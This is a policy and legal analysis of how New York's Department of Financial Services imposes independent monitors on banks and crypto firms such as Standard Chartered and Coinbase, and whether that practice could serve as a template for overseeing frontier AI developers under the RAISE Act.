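# New York Department of Financial Services monitors as a template for overseeing frontier AI developers

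## The Department, its monitors and the argument for copying them

The New York State Department of Financial Services (the Department) licenses and supervises banks, insurers, money transmitters and virtual-currency firms that do business in the state. Since 2012 it has settled some of its larger enforcement cases by requiring the company to take on an independent monitor, an outside person or firm that reviews the company's compliance with the law and reports to the Department at the company's expense. From 1 January 2027 the Department will also be responsible for New York's law on the most capable artificial intelligence models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It will then oversee AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and its use of monitors at banks is a possible template for that work.

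New York set up a Banking Department in 1851 and an Insurance Department in 1859, according to Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow's (2026) testimony to the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*. The state merged the two in October 2011 to form the Department of Financial Services. The 2008 financial crisis had drawn attention to companies whose business did not fit neatly into either category. The standard example was AIG, an insurer that sold credit protection through a unit that no insurance regulator supervised. The statute that created the Department gave it the powers of both predecessors, plus authority over some financial products that neither had covered.

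Its remit has kept widening. In 2015 the Department introduced a licence for virtual-currency businesses, the BitLicense. According to Asrow's testimony, a 2025 law requires "buy now, pay later" lenders to be licensed and supervised by the Department. The Department also supervises the New York branches of foreign banks, which is how Standard Chartered of London and Deutsche Bank of Frankfurt came to have New York monitors.

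Most of the Department's published enforcement cases end in a consent order, a settlement that the Department issues as a binding administrative order without a judge. The company usually accepts a set of findings, pays a penalty and takes on duties for the following years, which in some orders include accepting a monitor. In *NYDFS Monitorships*, Matthew Levine, who once ran the Department's enforcement side, traces the practice to the two-year monitorship that the Department imposed on Standard Chartered in 2012. He counts more than a dozen monitorships of large firms between 2012 and 2018, most of which had ended by 2019 or 2020. Writing soon after a settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in January 2023, he was wary of announcing a revival because the Department had imposed or threatened a monitor in three recent cases, but only Coinbase had received a traditional one.

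### Monitors, consultants, examiners and auditors

Several sorts of outsider may go through a supervised company's files, and the names are easy to confuse. Four questions separate them.

| | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who receives the report? | What triggers the review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | The Department, or the company with the Department's approval | The company | The Department, usually with a copy to the company | Serious compliance failures, normally set out in a consent order |
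| Independent consultant | Usually the company, subject to the Department's approval | The company | The company and the Department, as the order provides | A consent order that sets a particular task of review or repair |
| Examiner | The Department, from its own staff | The supervised industries, through assessments | The Department, which sends its findings to the company | The supervisory calendar; no suspicion is necessary |
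| Auditor | The company | The company | The company's board or managers, and a regulator where a rule requires it | A recurring duty to check against a stated standard |

The Department ordinarily supervises companies through examinations. Its staff inspect a company's books, systems and people on a regular cycle, but they may find a problem that nobody then fixes. One example is the New York branch of National Bank of Pakistan, which had about $188 million in assets. According to Levine, weaknesses in the branch's anti-money-laundering controls persisted through six examination cycles between 2014 and 2020, despite a 2016 settlement with the Department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He calls such a long wait for a strong regulatory response practically unheard of.

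The consent order that followed in 2022 shows how the Department can hold the other instruments in reserve. The bank paid $35 million and had a year to fix the problems at the branch. The Department would then decide whether the bank must hire an independent consultant to evaluate the fixes, and it kept the right to impose a monitor after reading the evaluation.

The Department appoints a monitor when it has concluded that a company needs outside help to fix its failures. It can do this before there is a consent order. Coinbase had a monitor from February 2022, almost a year before it settled. The company pays for the monitor, but Levine points out that the Department's enforcement and supervisory staff must spend time managing the work. He takes this as a reason to expect the Department to impose monitors only where it believes they are needed.

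A consultant can be hard to distinguish from a monitor. Robinhood Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the brokerage Robinhood, had already hired a compliance consultant when it settled with the Department in August 2022. The Department let the same firm become the independent consultant under the order. The terms of the new engagement had to state that the consultant would report to the Department, which could replace it after six months with a consultant of its own choosing. The arrangement closely resembled a monitorship in who paid, who received the reports and what triggered the appointment. The difference is that the company first chose the consultant, and Levine notes that one might see the consultant as reviewing its own work.

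Auditors have the weakest ties to the regulator. The company hires them, and they return at fixed intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires such audits and also takes effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported. New York's Act does not require them.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with legislators that they would change it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". They made the changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that New York's governor and legislature use to revise a newly enacted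 law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of a weaker California statute, and legislators bargained for measures that went further. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, in force from 1 January 2027.

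The oversight office inside the Department resulted from this bargain. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, listed it among the agreed changes to the December 2025 statute, along with a revenue threshold and lower penalties. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presented the office as an addition to California's requirements, funded by fees on developers.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death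 or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement on their identity and ownership. The office makes rules and receives the filings, while the Attorney General sues over most violations.

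S. 8828 places the office "within" the Department and makes it answerable to the superintendent, but does not name it. The name comes from Hochul's January 2026 proposal for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). According to the National Law Review (2026), DIGIT would also coordinate state policy on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. That February, Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", a looser tie than the statute's. By the end of November, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) described DIGIT as the body that implements the Act within the Department.

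The office is new and small. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the Attorney General announced her own unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

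### Why the office sits in the Department

Officials have explained the choice of a financial regulator only briefly. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reprints the governor's signing release, in which Hochul praised the law for building on California's but gave no reason for the choice of agency. In the same release, Asrow came closer to giving a reason when she called the Department a leader in rules for the responsible adoption of AI by financial companies. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials also said the placement built on what the agency already had.

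Asrow's February testimony gives some idea of what that was, although she did not offer it as a defence of the placement or mention the RAISE Act. In 2024 she had developed guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, on customer service and complaints at virtual-currency firms, and on cybersecurity risks. The Department had finished rolling out amendments to its cybersecurity regulation in November 2025. It had also tripled its virtual-currency team during the four years she ran it, which is perhaps the closest precedent for an agency of bank and insurance supervisors learning a technical industry. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act when Hochul announced Gilman's appointment. The lawyers at DWT inferred from the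 Department's cybersecurity record that it might seek a similar lead in AI.

Neither the signing release nor Asrow's testimony mentions monitorships. The officials base their case on the Department's experience with technology rules. A reader could accept all of that case and still doubt that a bank monitor belongs in an AI laboratory, so copying the monitorships needs a separate argument.

### The template argument

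The argument runs from the Department's record with financial firms to a recommendation about AI developers, and it has four premises:

1. The monitors found and fixed things that ordinary supervision had not.
2. They did so because of how the Department chose and directed them.
3. The AI office has, or could get, the powers that produced them.
4. Compliance with an AI safety framework can be checked in the same way.

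If all four hold, New York already has a working method for checking whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, and an agency that knows how to use it.

The claim that monitors found and fixed problems needs separate evidence for the finding and the fixing. At National Bank of Pakistan, examiners had already found the weaknesses several times, but the bank had not fixed them. Getting a company to fix a known problem is useful, but it is different from discovering conduct that examiners missed. The difference matters a good deal for AI developers, because no state examiner has already inspected their systems.

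A monitorship may have ended well for reasons other than the monitor. The company had usually paid a large penalty and needed the Department's continued permission to do business, and its managers may have decided to spend heavily on compliance whoever was monitoring them. The premise about choice and direction covers only one possible cause, which is that the Department selected or approved the reviewer, set the tasks and read the reports. If the main cause was the fear of losing a licence, a state could copy the Department's selection rules exactly and get much weaker results.

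The Department and the AI office start with different powers. The Department's monitors went into companies that it licensed and whose books its examiners could already inspect, whereas a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement with the AI office and sends it reports. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "or could get". A power might come from a regulation, a new statute or the terms of a settlement, and each has its own legal limits. If the office lacks the powers today but the other premises hold, the argument becomes a case for legislation.

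The last premise concerns what the monitor reviews. A bank monitor checks transactions and customer files against rules that the state wrote, whereas under the RAISE Act the developer writes the standard in its own framework. The statute lists ten matters that a framework must describe, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, but it leaves most of the content to the company. The company may also revise the framework if it publishes and justifies any material change within thirty days. A monitor in an AI developer would have to establish what the framework required on a given date, whether staff followed it, and whether the tests behind a statement such as "this model is below the threshold" could support it.

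## How the Department obtains a monitor and what the order says

In recent cases, the Department has taken roughly three years to move from a routine examination to a consent order. Its powers come from two statutes. The Banking Law covers state-chartered banks, the New York offices of foreign banks, and licensed firms such as money transmitters. The Financial Services Law, which created the Department, gives the superintendent who heads it further powers to investigate and penalise. Coinbase came under both because it held a money transmitter licence as well as a BitLicense. The January 2023 Coinbase order also sets out how the case developed, so it is a good example to follow.

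### From examination to investigation

Under *N.Y. Banking Law Section 36*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the superintendent may examine a state-chartered bank whenever this seems "necessary or advisable". Examiners must visit each bank at least once a year, although the superintendent may extend the interval to eighteen months for a strong, well-managed bank with less than $1 billion in assets. They review the bank's financial condition, management policies, compliance with the law and anything else the superintendent prescribes. They may inspect all the books of a foreign bank's New York branch at any time. A company that refuses an examination pays a penalty for each day it refuses.

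The power is much narrower outside the supervised industries. The superintendent can examine a company that merely does business with a bank only if a judge finds this necessary to check the bank's capital or the safety of its depositors. The superintendent may also go through anyone's relevant records to determine whether they have broken the Banking Law, but this power is limited to a particular inquiry and does not include a right to return every year.

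The Department examines money transmitters and virtual-currency firms as part of its licensing regime; the general power of examination in Section 36 does not name them. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* with Coinbase, the company signed a supervisory agreement when it received its licences in January 2017. It had therefore accepted the Department's oversight before anything went wrong.

The Department began examining Coinbase in May 2020, covering the eighteen months to the end of 2019. That September it sent the company's leaders a report that described serious gaps in the controls against money laundering and sanctions violations. Coinbase promised improvements, hired an independent consultant as the Department required, and adopted a plan to fix the problems after the consultant reported in February 2021. This was ordinary supervision, conducted out of public view. Section 36 makes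 examination reports confidential and protects them from subpoena unless the superintendent decides that publication would serve the public. Outsiders usually learn what the examiners found only if the Department later publishes a consent order.

The next step is an enforcement investigation. Section 404 of the Financial Services Law, in the New York State Senate's *Powers of the financial frauds and consumer protection unit* (2025), lets the superintendent investigate once the unit has a "reasonable suspicion" of fraud or misconduct. An examination report can easily provide grounds for that suspicion. In 2021, the Department opened an investigation into the problems its examiners had found at Coinbase the year before.

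Section 306 lets the superintendent investigate by subpoenaing witnesses, questioning them under oath and demanding any document the superintendent considers relevant (New York State Senate, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, 2014). Anyone who refuses without just cause commits a misdemeanour. Both examiners and senior officials can use a separate subpoena power under the Banking Law (vLex, *N.Y. Banking Law § 38 Power of Subpoena*, 2023).

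The Banking Law also lets the Department demand special reports from a bank, but these are useful only if the bank answers truthfully and fully. Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026) describes a case that took ten years, and Kleiner and Gonzalez's *NYDFS Swedbank Order Offers Lessons On Candor* (2026) identifies the bank as Swedbank of Stockholm. In 2016, after a leak of about 11.5 million records from a Panamanian law firm, the Department asked Swedbank to report any connections with the firm. The New York branch replied only for itself and denied any, although the home office allegedly knew of links through customers of its Baltic subsidiaries. In 2018 the Department asked again. The bank's outside counsel promised a global search, but the bank left out the Baltic subsidiaries without telling the Department. The Department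 received substantive documents from those subsidiaries only in March 2019, after press reports had alerted it.

The Department has the right to examine only a foreign bank's New York offices and the records the bank keeps in the state, so it had to rely on Swedbank for the Baltic files. It would have similar difficulty with an AI developer whose staff and records are in California.

### Orders and penalties

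Section 39 of the Banking Law, in the New York State Senate's *Orders of superintendent* (2025), lets the superintendent issue five kinds of order without a court's permission. The superintendent can direct a firm to appear and explain an apparent violation, to stop unauthorised or unsafe practices, to make up a shortfall in its capital, to restore its reserves, or to keep its books in a particular form. The section applies to a long list of banks and licence holders, from foreign banks to cheque cashers, but not to AI developers.

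An injunction is harder to get because, under the New York State Senate's *Injunction to restrain violation of this chapter* (2014), the superintendent must persuade a judge that a violation is likely and that it will cause irreparable injury to the people of the state.

Under Section 44 of the Banking Law, the superintendent may levy penalties only after notice and a hearing. The maximum penalties, which FindLaw lists, apply to each violation for each day it continues.

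| | Ordinary violation | Violation with a pattern of misconduct, a loss or a gain | Knowing misconduct with losses that threaten the firm's soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money transmitters and similar licence holders | $2,500 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Banks and foreign bank branches | $5,000 | $25,000 | $250,000, or 1 per cent of assets if that is lower |

The Financial Services Law sets lower penalties for violations that the Banking Law does not cover. According to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2014), the superintendent may levy up to $5,000 for an intentional fraud involving a financial product and up to $1,000 for most other offences.

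A contested penalty is very hard to predict from these figures, because section 44 does not define what counts as one violation. At $15,000 a day, a single violation would take more than nine years to reach the $50 million that Coinbase paid, and Coinbase had held its licences for only six. However, the company also had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions. If each were a separate violation, even the lowest rate would produce $250 million in a day. The Coinbase order lists factors that the Department weighed but gives no calculation.

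### Why companies sign

A company that fights the Department may inspect the documentary evidence against it, cross-examine witnesses and present its own evidence at a hearing under the Financial Services Law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 305*. If the superintendent orders a penalty under section 44 of the Banking Law, the company has thirty days to ask a court to review it. Most published cases still end in a settlement, probably because the company needs the Department's permission to do business.

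For a foreign bank, the threat comes from section 40 of the Banking Law, under which the superintendent may revoke its licence after notice and a hearing (New York State Senate, *Revocation of authorization certificate or license or suspension of activities*). The grounds for revocation include those on which the superintendent may take possession of a bank, including the violation of any law (Justia, *When Superintendent May Take Possession of Banking Organization*, 2019). If one of the grounds exists and depositors or the public need protection, the superintendent may suspend or limit the bank's activities for up to ninety days without a hearing.

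Even a short suspension could badly damage a bank that clears dollars in New York. Clearing means processing payments between banks, and many foreign banks handle their customers' dollar payments through a New York branch. If the branch stopped, those customers would need another bank at once. In August 2012 the Department ordered Standard Chartered to explain why it should keep its licence and its dollar clearing. Just over a week later the bank agreed to pay $340 million and take a monitor for two years. A commentator quoted by Levine wrote that the settlement had "upended the regulatory dynamics of the international banking world".

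The Department has similar power over cryptocurrency firms. Paxos, a New York trust company, issued a dollar-backed token for the exchange Binance. In February 2023 the Department ordered Paxos to stop issuing the token because of unresolved problems in how Paxos oversaw Binance, as Law360 reported. The two sides settled in August 2025, two and a half years after Paxos lost the product.

A company can weaken this threat if it can get a licence from another regulator. Four days after the settlement, Paxos announced that it had applied for a national charter, which would put it under a federal supervisor. A firm that gave up its New York licence but kept operating in the state would gain nothing. Under the New York State Senate's *Unlicensed activities prohibited* (2025), it would face the same scale of penalties, which can double if consumers are harmed, and the superintendent could order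 it to pay restitution.

The evidence also favours settlement, because by the time negotiations begin the Department may have years of examination reports and a record of the company's promises to fix the problems. Coinbase had acknowledged its most serious failures to the Department, and internal and external reviews had raised some of them since at least 2018. A contested hearing could also reveal more of the record than negotiated findings would.

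Finally, the Department can offer a lower penalty and an end to the case. Section 44 requires the superintendent to consider cooperation and good faith, and allows the superintendent to reduce or cancel a penalty. The Department gave Coinbase credit for its cooperation, its willingness to sign the agreement that brought in the monitor, and its spending on compliance. It also promised to take no further action over the same conduct if Coinbase kept to the order. That promise did not bind federal agencies, other states or prosecutors.

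### Whether the Department can impose a monitor without consent

The Banking Law's sections on examinations, orders, revocation and penalties do not mention monitors. Nor do the Financial Services Law's sections on subpoenas, investigations, injunctions and civil penalties. The Department would have to rely on broader language to claim the power to require a monitor.

The best candidates for a power to impose a monitor are in the Banking Law. Section 39 lets the superintendent order a firm to stop unsafe practices. Section 14, in the New York State Senate's *Additional powers of the superintendent*, adds a general power to make orders "not inconsistent with law". The Department could argue that an order to stop unsafe practices may include a monitor when a firm has a long record of failed repairs and cannot stop those practices without outside supervision. The company could reply that legislators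 listed the kinds of order they wanted, including a separate subdivision that lets the superintendent dictate how a firm keeps its books, and wrote none for monitors.

No court had to decide between these readings in Coinbase's case, because the company and the Department both signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for the monitor. The Department still described itself as having "required" the company to hire a monitor in February 2022, and Levine writes of the Department "imposing" one.

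Once a company has signed an agreement to have a monitor, the Department doesn't need a separate power to impose one, because section 44 of the Banking Law allows penalties for breach of "any written agreement entered into with the superintendent". Under the New York State Senate's *Removal and prohibition*, causing or taking part in a breach of such an agreement is also a ground for removing someone from a supervised firm.

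A statute that gave the AI office all the powers in sections 36, 39 and 44 would still contain no express power to appoint a monitor. The Department obtained its monitors by bargaining with companies that had a good deal to lose, so the AI office would need either comparable leverage or an express power to appoint monitors.

### The terms of the Coinbase order

By the end of 2021 Coinbase's business had outgrown its compliance staff, and its first repair plan was not working. The memorandum of 10 February 2022 provided for a monitor, who started in April and reported in August. The consent order of January 2023 extended this monitorship and left several important terms to earlier documents.

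The Department selected the monitor to assess Coinbase's programme for preventing money laundering and sanctions violations and to help the company correct the programme's weaknesses. After the August report, the monitor also worked with Coinbase on a second repair plan. The monitor therefore helped design repairs that it then evaluated for the Department, which is a possible conflict of interest even when the regulator makes the appointment.

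**Access.** Coinbase promised to "cooperate fully" with the monitor. The order does not specify which records, systems or employees the monitor would have access to. It keeps in force the terms in the memorandum and in the monitor's engagement letter with Coinbase. A state using the Coinbase monitorship as a model would need both documents, because the outcome of a dispute over access would depend on their wording.

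The monitor had to send the Department a final report describing the completed repairs, evaluating the compliance programme and making recommendations for any remaining work. The order does not require anyone to publish the report.

Coinbase paid the monitor's fees. It also had to pay a $50 million penalty and spend at least another $50 million on compliance within two years, and it could count the monitor's fees towards the compliance spending. This reduced the company's incentive to keep the monitor's bills low, although higher bills left less money for staff and systems.

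Coinbase had sixty days to consult the monitor and submit a detailed spending plan for the Department's approval. It then had to report its spending every quarter. The Department could refuse to count money spent outside the plan and could claim whatever remained unspent after two years, so Coinbase could not save money by delaying the fixes.

**Length.** The monitorship was to run for another twelve months from the date of the order, and the Department could extend it "in its sole regulatory discretion". The order sets no maximum length and no test Coinbase could meet to end the monitorship. Coinbase agreed that no court or outside agency could review any provision of the order, so it had little protection against an extension it thought unnecessary.

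If the Department believed that Coinbase had materially breached the order, it would send written notice. Coinbase would then normally have ten days to appear before the Department and show that there was no breach, that the breach was immaterial or that it had cured the problem. If it failed to do so, that would count as presumptive evidence of a breach, and the Department could then use all its ordinary remedies.

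The order outlasts the monitor because its provisions remain in force until the Department ends or changes them. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the Department previously refused to terminate consent orders or confirm that a matter was closed. A September 2025 policy statement allows a company to apply for a Notice of Satisfaction, which officially closes the matter. The policy covers settlements and orders from the Department's investigations and supervision, but not the outcomes of contested administrative hearings or court cases.

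### Lighter and heavier orders

The Department can impose more or less outside review than Coinbase accepted. The lightest form involving a monitor is the threat of one, which National Bank of Pakistan faced in 2022. The bank's $35 million penalty equalled almost a fifth of its New York branch's assets, but the Department required no new outside reviewer at the start of the bank's year of repairs and relied on the threat of a monitor to get them done.

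Robinhood Crypto accepted an outside reviewer from the start. It paid $30 million and kept its existing consultant, who had to help with remediation and report progress to the Department, according to Orrick's *NYDFS Fines Trading Platform for BSA/AML, Transaction Monitoring and Cybersecurity Lapses* (2022). This was milder than a monitor chosen by the Department, but the review was broader than that of Coinbase's monitor, which dealt with money laundering and sanctions. Levine lists the rules on virtual currency, money transmission, cybersecurity and transaction monitoring as within the Robinhood review.

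The Department praised Coinbase's cooperation and complained that Robinhood Crypto was slow to cooperate, yet Coinbase got the stricter form of review. Cooperation may have reduced Coinbase's penalty, but the Department still required a monitor once it concluded that the company could not fix its problems alone.

The most severe orders combine a monitor with limits on the company's business. In August 2014 the Department fined Standard Chartered another $300 million and extended its monitorship by two years. It also made the bank suspend dollar clearing for high-risk retail business customers of its Hong Kong subsidiary. The suspension reduced the risk while the bank repaired its controls, and it showed other banks that the Department would act on its threat to restrict dollar clearing.

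The table sets these orders beside some later ones. It is only a selection and leaves out most of the monitorships that Levine counted.

| Company | Year of order | Penalty | Form of outside review | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | 2012 | $340 million | Monitor | Two years |
| Standard Chartered | 2014 | $300 million | Monitor, with limits on dollar clearing | Two more years |
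| Deutsche Bank | 2017 | $425 million | Monitor | Extended in 2017 and again in 2019 |
| National Bank of Pakistan | 2022 | $35 million | Monitor in reserve | Decision after one year of repairs |
| Robinhood Crypto | 2022 | $30 million | Consultant who reports to the Department | Department may replace the consultant after six months |
| Coinbase | 2023 | $50 million | Monitor, in place since April 2022 | Twelve more months, extendable without a fixed limit |
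| Paxos | 2025 | $26.5 million | None reported; the Department approves a compliance plan | Not reported |
| Swedbank | 2026 | $50 million | None reported | None reported |

Paxos belongs below National Bank of Pakistan on this scale. Besides the penalty, it agreed to spend $22 million on compliance under a plan the Department had approved. The commitment is much like Coinbase's, but Law360's account of the settlement mentions no monitor to check the results. The payments company Block is harder to place because the summary in Compliance Week's *All NYDFS articles* covers only the penalty, $40 million in 2025 over alleged failures to report suspicious activity, and not the other terms.

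The reported terms of several 2026 orders are lighter still, and none of the accounts below mentions a monitor. Orrick describes Swedbank's duties as paying the penalty within ten days and cooperating fully with the Department. Mondaq's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* reports that the insurer Delta Dental settled a cybersecurity case for that amount in April. According to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*, a money transmitter paid $250,000 in August over weaknesses discovered after a ransomware attack.

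The difference may depend on whether a firm still had problems to fix. The size of the penalty does not explain it, since Swedbank paid as much as Coinbase. Swedbank's offence was withholding documents between 2016 and 2019, which a monitor in 2026 could not have undone. The money transmitter had already fixed the weaknesses the Department identified. But Coinbase was still clearing its backlog when the Department required a monitor in February 2022. Levine observes that Coinbase and Robinhood Crypto were both recent licence holders that had expanded very quickly.

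## What the monitors at Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and Coinbase achieved

Within two years of Standard Chartered's 2012 settlement, its monitor discovered a fault that ordinary supervision had missed: the software for flagging suspicious payments in New York did not work as the bank believed. At Deutsche Bank and Coinbase, other people made the main discoveries on the public record, and the monitors worked mostly on fixing the problems. The monitors also missed problems. Illegal payments continued at Standard Chartered for almost two years after it agreed to a monitor, and Deutsche Bank kept a customer over whom the Department later penalised it.

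Nearly all of this evidence comes from negotiated consent orders, in which neither side had much reason to dwell on what a monitor had missed. The monitors' own reports would be a better source, but the orders contain only short summaries of them. Outsiders have to request the full reports under New York's Freedom of Information Law. In *Standard Chartered*, Scantling requested the bank's monitor reports up to the end of 2013 this way.

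### How transaction monitoring and look-backs work

Banks check payments automatically at two points. Before a payment goes through, screening software compares the names and places in it with sanctions lists, and the bank can block the payment if there is a match. Afterwards, transaction monitoring software searches completed payments for patterns that may indicate money laundering.

Transaction monitoring software checks each customer's payments against conditions called detection rules, which the Department's orders call detection scenarios. For example, a bank that wants to notice customers who suddenly send far more money abroad than usual might set a rule that raises an alert when a customer's foreign payments over seven days total more than $50,000 and exceed five times the customer's weekly average. Sending $60,000 in a week would set off an alert for a customer who averages $4,000,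 but not for one who averages $15,000, because five times $15,000 is $75,000.

NYDFS explained in the Coinbase order that the thresholds may also depend on the customer's risk rating. The company should set this rating when the customer opens an account, based on the customer's identity, business and source of money. A transfer that triggers no alert for a low-risk customer may trigger one for a high-risk customer, so the software applies the wrong threshold if the rating is wrong.

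When an alert flags a payment, a trained employee examines it and either closes the alert or investigates further. The company must report suspicious activity to the federal government within thirty days of detecting it.

Any of these stages can fail. Criminals who guess the rule can keep their payments small, and employees may let alerts pile up. A mistake in the software is harder to notice, because nothing shows that an alert is missing. In the example above, a programmer might have added up the payments for each account instead of each customer. Someone who sent $30,000 from each of two accounts would then trigger no alert, although the written rule covers the combined $60,000.

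A tester can catch this mistake by replaying old payments. The tester works out from the written rule which payments should have set off alerts, compares that list with the alerts the software produced, and investigates the differences. This checks whether the software follows the rule, but not whether the rule is any good, because a launderer the rule doesn't cover will be missing from both lists.

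A look-back corrects past failures in a similar way. Once a bank knows that a check has failed, it works out which period and customers the failure affected and recovers the records. It then runs the corrected rule on the old payments, or has employees review the old alerts again. Finally, it files the reports it should have filed at the time and decides whether to keep the customers.

A look-back can only cover records the company kept. When the Department asked Coinbase for data on its handling of suspicious activity in 2018 and 2019, the company could not give a meaningful answer because it had not adequately tracked or retained the information.

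### Standard Chartered

The Department's own investigators uncovered the conduct that led to Standard Chartered's first settlement. On 6 August 2012 the Department accused the bank of hiding roughly 60,000 dollar payments for Iranian clients between 2001 and 2007, worth at least $250 billion. The Department's *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) described how employees abroad edited payment messages before sending them to New York. They removed the names of Iranian banks or inserted phrases such as "NO NAME GIVEN". They could not leave the name blank, because the payment system would have filled it in.

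Until November 2008, American rules allowed some dollar payments for Iranian banks if they started and ended at non-Iranian banks outside the United States. The Department acknowledged in its *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) that some of the edited payments might therefore have been lawful. But the editing stopped anyone in New York from checking. It also defeated ordinary supervision. The editing continued while the Department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the branch under a formal supervisory action from 2004 to 2007.

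The August 2012 order also directed the bank to accept and pay for an on-premises monitor chosen by the Department. The Department was therefore claiming the power under section 39 of the Banking Law to order a monitor without the bank's agreement. The bank settled eight days later, the day before the hearing, so nobody tested the claim.

*Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services* (Lawsky, 2012) announced that the monitor would evaluate the New York branch's money-laundering controls and the bank's corrections to them. The settlement also put the Department's examiners on site and required the bank to keep permanent staff in New York to audit its foreign offices' customer checks. The two sides signed the full consent order on 21 September 2012.

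#### The test of the detection rules

The New York branch kept its detection rules in a rulebook. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients* (2014), the monitor gathered historical data and tried to test the rules by following the rulebook's procedures. Most of the rules in the software did not match the rulebook. Some contained errors and others were incomplete, so the software had missed a significant number of payments that the bank should have reviewed. Many of these came from the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary and its branches in the United Arab Emirates.

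The monitor found the fault by comparing the written rules with the software's behaviour on real payments. An examiner who read only the rules would have found them orderly. The bank could have made the same comparison, but the Department found that the bank had not adequately tested the system before or after installing it, or adequately audited it. Standard Chartered accepted responsibility for the deficiencies in the *New York State Department of Financial Services' Consent Order*.

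This is the strongest evidence in the three cases that a monitor can discover something important, but the Department did not publish the number of missed payments. It also called them only "potentially high-risk", which means that someone should have looked at them, not that they were criminal.

The discovery led to the August 2014 order, which imposed the penalty, the longer monitorship and the Hong Kong suspension. The order also required Standard Chartered to drop many small and medium-sized business customers in the United Arab Emirates or stop clearing dollars for them. The bank could not open dollar accounts for new customers in New York without the Department's approval, and it had to obtain the sender's name and address for payments of $3,000 or more from its own foreign offices.

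The Hong Kong suspension, the limits on new accounts and the identity requirements were to last until the detection rules worked to a standard the monitor approved. The monitor therefore had a say in when the bank could resume some of its business, which gave the bank a much better reason to cooperate than a list of recommendations would have.

The repairs still took years. The original two-year engagement and its two-year extension should have ended in 2016, but in April 2017 the Department and the bank agreed to continue the engagement until 31 December 2018. A Reuters report in Business Standard described the worldwide upgrade of the bank's technology as daunting. It also said that Ellen Zimiles of Navigant Consulting had tested the bank's software and found that it missed millions of possible violations. That test may not have been part of the Department's monitorship, because Navigant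 was the monitor under the bank's separate agreement with federal prosecutors from July 2015 to March 2019 (Department of Justice, 2019).

#### The payments that continued

In April 2019 the Department fined Standard Chartered again, for $180 million. It found that the bank had processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments worth more than $600 million for Iranian parties between November 2008 and July 2014. The bank had also handled about $20 million of illegal payments involving Syria, Sudan, Myanmar and Cuba. These payments began after the period covered by the 2012 settlement and continued into the monitorship.

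Some customers in Iran sent payment instructions through the bank's website. Others faxed them to the Dubai branch, and the fax headers often showed Iran's country code, +98. Several companies pretended to be based in Dubai, and two relationship managers advised such customers on how to avoid detection.

Bank employees discovered in March 2012 that dozens of clients had used the online system from Iran. An IT employee wrote that the bank could block Iranian internet addresses if "the business agrees". The business did not agree, and the bank did not fully shut off online access from sanctioned countries until July 2014. It blocked faxes from those countries in May 2014, which took less than a week.

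The Department did not say how much of the $600 million moved after the monitor's appointment. One front company accounted for more than $150 million, but its payments ended in June 2012, so at most $450 million, and probably much less, moved during the monitorship. Several dozen illegal payments went through New York as late as 2014.

The Department credited the discovery of these payments to an investigation it had pursued since 2013, not to the monitor. The monitor's brief may be part of the reason. Orrick's *Upon Review, NYDFS Requires International Bank to Continue Independent Monitoring* (2017) described the original task as evaluating the New York branch's compliance with money-laundering and sanctions rules. Someone in New York could see a payment from a Dubai company, but probably not the fax header or internet address that connected it with Iran. But the 2014 test had identified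 the branches in the Emirates as a main source of unexamined payments. A monitor who followed those payments back to Dubai would have found employees who had been warning their managers about Iran since late 2009.

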